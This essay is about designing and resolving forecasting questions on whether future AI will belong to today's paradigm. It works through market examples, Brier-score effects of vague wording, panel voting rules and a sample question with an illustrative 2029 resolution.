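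Manifold's traders use play money, which may give them little reason to correct a bad price. They do sometimes move prices close to certainty, as in *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, which stood at 97% in December 2025. But that market had only weeks to run, while anyone correcting the 64% price in April 2026 would have tied up their play money for eight months.

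The 97% market also had clearer terms. It resolves "no" only if the leading architecture differs from transformers as much as transformers differ from recurrent networks, and "yes" if the result is too close to call. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) used another broad phrase, "transformer derived", and its 66 forecasters put the probability at 94%. Both forecasts are consistent with the idea that doubt about the terms is lowering the probability in the Frankle and Rush market, but both questions also had earlier deadlines.

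Unclear terms seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. A trader who gives 98% if hybrids count as transformers and 20% if they don't would arrive at 64% only if she thought there was a 44% chance that the judge would exclude hybrids. That seems high given Rush's lenient ruling on mixture-of-experts models. Someone could separate the causes by giving the same people two versions of the question on the same day, one with a definition and one without.

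### What unclear terms do to a score

Now take a forecaster who gives 90% on one reading and 20% on the other, and who thinks there is a 30% chance that the judge will choose the second. Her overall probability is:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Someone who sees only the 69% can't tell whether she is unsure about AI or about the judge.

Leaving the reading unspecified also makes her forecast less accurate. If her probabilities are well judged, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). When the question specifies the reading in advance, she expects a score of 0.09 on the first reading and 0.16 on the second, or 0.111 on average, weighted by how often each occurs. When it doesn't, she has to answer 69% and expects 0.69 × 0.31, or 0.214. If she overlooks the second reading and answers 90%, her expected score is 0.258.

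The vague wording therefore adds 0.103 to her expected score, nearly doubling it, although she knows just as much about AI and lower scores are better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting research, cites a statistical correction that improved Brier scores from 0.0999 to 0.0934. The increase from the vague wording in this example is about sixteen times as large as that improvement.

### The clairvoyance test

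Decision analysts check a question by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future. If the clairvoyant would have to ask what the author meant before answering, the question isn't ready. Frankle and Rush's bet fails this test because someone who knew every layer of every model and every benchmark score on 1 January 2027 would still have to ask whether Kimi K3 is "Transformer-like" and which benchmarks to count.

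*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) comes much closer to passing. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that US real GDP per head will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They named the official data series and improved the terms in public over two days. One clause they added requires growth to be measured from the previous peak. Without it, an economy that fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 98 would have counted as growing by 15.3%. Under another clause, only humans count as "heads", in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

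Their terms also cover close calls. If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for the government's third estimate. Once the bet settles, no revision can reopen it. The weak point is that they plan to choose an arbiter only if a dispute arises, when each side will already know which candidates favour it.

The clairvoyance test doesn't show whether a question is worth asking. The imaginary 2007 question about the PASCAL VOC contest would have passed the test and still missed the arrival of deep learning.

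### What to settle before opening the question

The question writer should start with a named definition, because questions with similar titles can have opposite rules. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* counts a diffusion language model as a new architecture, but not a mixture-of-experts model. Under the narrow definition, a diffusion model built on a transformer does not count as new. The writer should then list the core and the permitted changes below the definition, as with Lakatos's two lists. Matthew Barnett's list on Manifold, for example, explicitly allows external tools, search and retrieval.

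The question writer should replace "current" with a reference date, and "most" and "mainly" with thresholds in stated units. When one number could mislead, the writer can ask for several signs. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* requires at least two of three criteria to be met, drawn from three prominent companies that publish their revenue. The bettor who expects no crash puts the chance of losing at about 4%, mostly from oddities such as fraud at one of the companies.

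The question writer also has to say which system counts. "The first AGI" could mean the first one a company builds, announces or lets outsiders test, and those could be three different systems. Barnett avoids the issue by deciding himself which public model is the most capable. That is quick, but traders then have to forecast his judgment as well as the technology.

Question writers should rank the sources of evidence, since a launch post and a technical report may describe the same layer differently. Released weights and code should come first because anyone can inspect them. An outside auditor's findings come next, then the developer's technical report, then the developer's answers to written questions, and finally press reports.

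Some developers will disclose nothing. Barnett's market does not resolve until information about the architecture appears, which may never happen. The alternatives are to void the question or assume an answer, and the choice can change a forecast considerably. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the first AGI will belong to the 2026 paradigm, and that its developer would keep the design secret in 10% of those cases but in 50% of the cases where the design is new.

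| If the developer discloses nothing, the question | Correct forecast |
|---|---|
| waits until the facts come out | 60% |
| resolves "yes" | 80% |
| resolves "no" | 54% |
| becomes void | 73% |

Voiding the question when nobody discloses the design removes more "no" cases than "yes" cases, so it isn't neutral here. A question writer who still prefers voiding should warn forecasters that their probabilities apply only if someone discloses the design.

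The question still needs a rule that voids it if the event never happens. Manifold's market on whether the first AGI will be a transformer becomes void if there is no AGI by 2049. If it resolved "no" instead, a trader who was sure that the first AGI would be a transformer but doubted that it would arrive by then would have to bet "no".

### Rules that rely on experts or on "dominance"

Manifold's *Are Transformers "the last technology to do all of ML" (before AGI)?* relies on published research and statements by leading researchers about what AGI required. An AI wrote these resolution criteria, and the question's creator marked them "low weight". The researchers already disagree, and they have reputations and companies at stake. They would also have to judge whether AGI could have arrived without a given breakthrough, which can't be learned just by building AGI with it.

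The criteria are written for a yes-or-no question, but traders choose among four options. One option is that transformers scale best, and another is that they are still key but need breakthroughs. Lantern could fit either, depending on whether its continual learning counts as a breakthrough. Traders gave 7% to the first option and 50% to the second, so most of the money could depend on how "breakthrough" is defined.

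Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* defines the dominant architecture as the one that is both the most widely adopted and the state of the art. A new design can be the state of the art for years before it is the most widely adopted, because companies keep running old models. The question covers language, vision, multimodal learning and time series, but has no rule for weighing benchmark results against use in products.

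Under the resolution rule, a hybrid containing transformer parts also never counts as a loss of dominance, so even a model with one attention layer in a hundred would count in the transformers' favor. Because this excludes the most likely way for transformers to be displaced, the market's 15% is weaker evidence than it appears that they will probably remain dominant. The author could fix the question by naming ten benchmarks, setting a minimum share of attention layers, and asking about adoption separately.

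### A bet that one side judged

Scott Alexander's bet on image generators shows that a forecasting question can go wrong even with a numerical threshold. In June 2022 he bet a reader that within three years an AI would correctly draw at least three of five odd scenes, such as a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball, given ten attempts at each. That September he announced that he had already won, based on images from Google's Imagen.

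Imagen did not generate images of people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots. Readers objected to the substitution, and some also thought the pictures got details wrong. A data-labelling company's raters then judged the pictures and decided against him. He withdrew his claim of victory, then made it again in 2025 with a newer model.

The bet's terms had no rule about substitutions and no standard for a correct picture. A robot farmer may be just as hard to draw as a human one, but the two sides hadn't agreed on that before they saw the results. Alexander also ruled first on his own bet, apparently in good faith, and the raters still disagreed with him.

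### Resolving by panel

A panel with no stake in the answer avoids the last problem. The author should name the members before the question opens and hide the forecasts from them until they have voted. Working alone, each member fills in the five-question checklist and applies the definition, citing evidence for every answer. Members compare answers only after everyone has finished. They may then correct errors of fact, such as a misread layer count, but the panel should publish the original answers along with the final ones.

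The question must state how many panel members have to agree, and four out of five is a sensible default. If a bare majority is enough, a panel of five always reaches a verdict, even if every member is guessing. If four must agree, five people tossing coins would still reach a verdict 37.5% of the time. If all five must agree, that falls to about 6%, but a panel whose members are each right 90% of the time, independently, would reach the right verdict in only 59% of cases. If only four must agree, the same panel would be right in 92% of cases and split in 8%, with almost no wrong verdicts.

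Members should practise on systems with published designs, such as Qwen3-Next, Kimi K3 and Brumby. High agreement during practice can be misleading if nearly every case has the same answer. If two members each call 17 of 20 systems "the same paradigm" and agree on 18, their agreement is 90%, but random labels in the same proportions would agree 74.5% of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides their improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.9 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or 0.61. If practice goes badly, the author should rewrite the definition before replacing the members.

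When too few members agree, the panel should report a split, with the votes and reasons. It is better to leave the question unscored than to score a split as 50%, which would give Ruth's 80% and Karim's 20% the same Brier score of 0.09 and reward anyone who had forecast 50%.

### A model question

**Will the first AI system to pass the work test belong to the AI paradigm of 1 December 2026?** Forecasters give a separate probability for each of the three definitions.

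- **Test.** An independent organisation named in the question sets 300 secret tasks from 30 office occupations. Each would take a professional about a week. The system passes if blind graders rate its work at least as good as a median professional's on 240 tasks.
- **System.** The first to pass by 31 December 2032, by date of testing, including all the software it used. Unreleased systems count. Nobody may help the system during the test.
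- **Broad definition.** Its learning and search used at least 10²⁴ operations. It still passes when testers switch off any hand-written instructions for solving particular kinds of task.
- **Middle definition.** It meets the broad definition, and gradient descent set more than half of the weights in its networks of ten or more layers. Methods that only estimate the gradient count. It still passes when testers switch off any other problem-solving component of a kind that leading developers weren't using on 1 December 2026, unless that component is itself such a network.
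- **Narrow definition.** It meets the middle definition, and text made up more than half of the tokens in its main network's pretraining. At least one in 20 of that network's token-mixing layers needs a memory that grows with every token it reads.
- **Permitted changes.** Anything that leaves these conditions true, including training after release, unwritten reasoning and writing tokens in a different order.
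- **Evidence, in order of priority.** Released weights and code; an auditor's report; the technical report; the developer's signed answers; press reports with named sources.
- **Missing evidence.** The panel waits up to 12 months after the test, then votes on what it has, without presuming either answer.
- **Judges.** Five engineers named in the question, with two reserves. Four must agree on each answer, and they publish their reasons.
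- **Void and split answers.** All three answers are void if no system passes in time. A split answer isn't scored. Later evidence doesn't reopen a verdict.

The minimum of one layer in 20 is deliberately far below the one in eight that Jamba and MiniMax-01 use, so that no known hybrid is close to the threshold.

In March 2029 Lantern passes by completing 258 tasks. It uses a hand-written planning program from 2028, so the testers run it again without the planner, and it completes 249. An auditor confirms the other facts.

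| Definition | Deciding facts | Votes for "yes" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Far more than 10²⁴ operations, and a pass without the planner | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Middle | Gradient descent set all the weights and makes the daily changes to them | 5 of 5 | Yes |
| Narrow | Three quarters of the mixing layers need a growing memory, but text was only 38% of the pretraining tokens | 1 of 5 | No |

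The dissenting engineer argues that video supplied most of the tokens but little of what a system needs for office work, so text was still the main source of Lantern's ability. She may well be right, but the author chose to count tokens because an auditor can check them, and the other four follow the wording.

Ruth had given 95%, 80% and 45% for the three definitions. Karim had given 90%, 60% and 20%, because his original 20% was about language models in the narrow sense. Ruth's average Brier score is 0.08 and Karim's is 0.07. If they had bet only on "current methods" and a judge had ruled "yes", Ruth would have scored 0.04 and Karim 0.64. Those scores would have greatly exaggerated their disagreement.

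### Old questions without definitions

Many questions that are already open or overdue define the current paradigm only with a phrase like "current methods" or "transformer-like". Whoever resolves one should first collect what the author and the forecasters wrote before the outcome was known. An author's early ruling, such as Rush's on mixture-of-experts models, should outweigh any later explanation. Examples in the question's original text are also good evidence of what it means.

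The judge should then list every reading that a reasonable forecaster could have held at the time and work out the answer under each. If the answers are all the same, the question can resolve normally despite the vague wording. If they differ, early statements may still favour one reading strongly enough to settle the question. Otherwise, the judge should void the question and publish the answer and the scores under each reading. A definition written after the event is fine for a new question, but nobody should use it to score the old one.

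Frankle and Rush's bet can probably be settled this way in January. Rush said in 2022 that he was betting that a "qualitatively different architecture" would come to dominate. Today's hybrids still rely on some full attention, so by that standard Frankle should win. Rush can fairly reply that he made the bet because of S4, and that layers much closer to S4 than to softmax attention now outnumber the attention layers in several leading open models. If he insisted on a strict reading, in which most layers must use softmax attention, nobody outside the companies that develop the top-scoring closed models could settle the bet, because those companies don't publish their layer counts.
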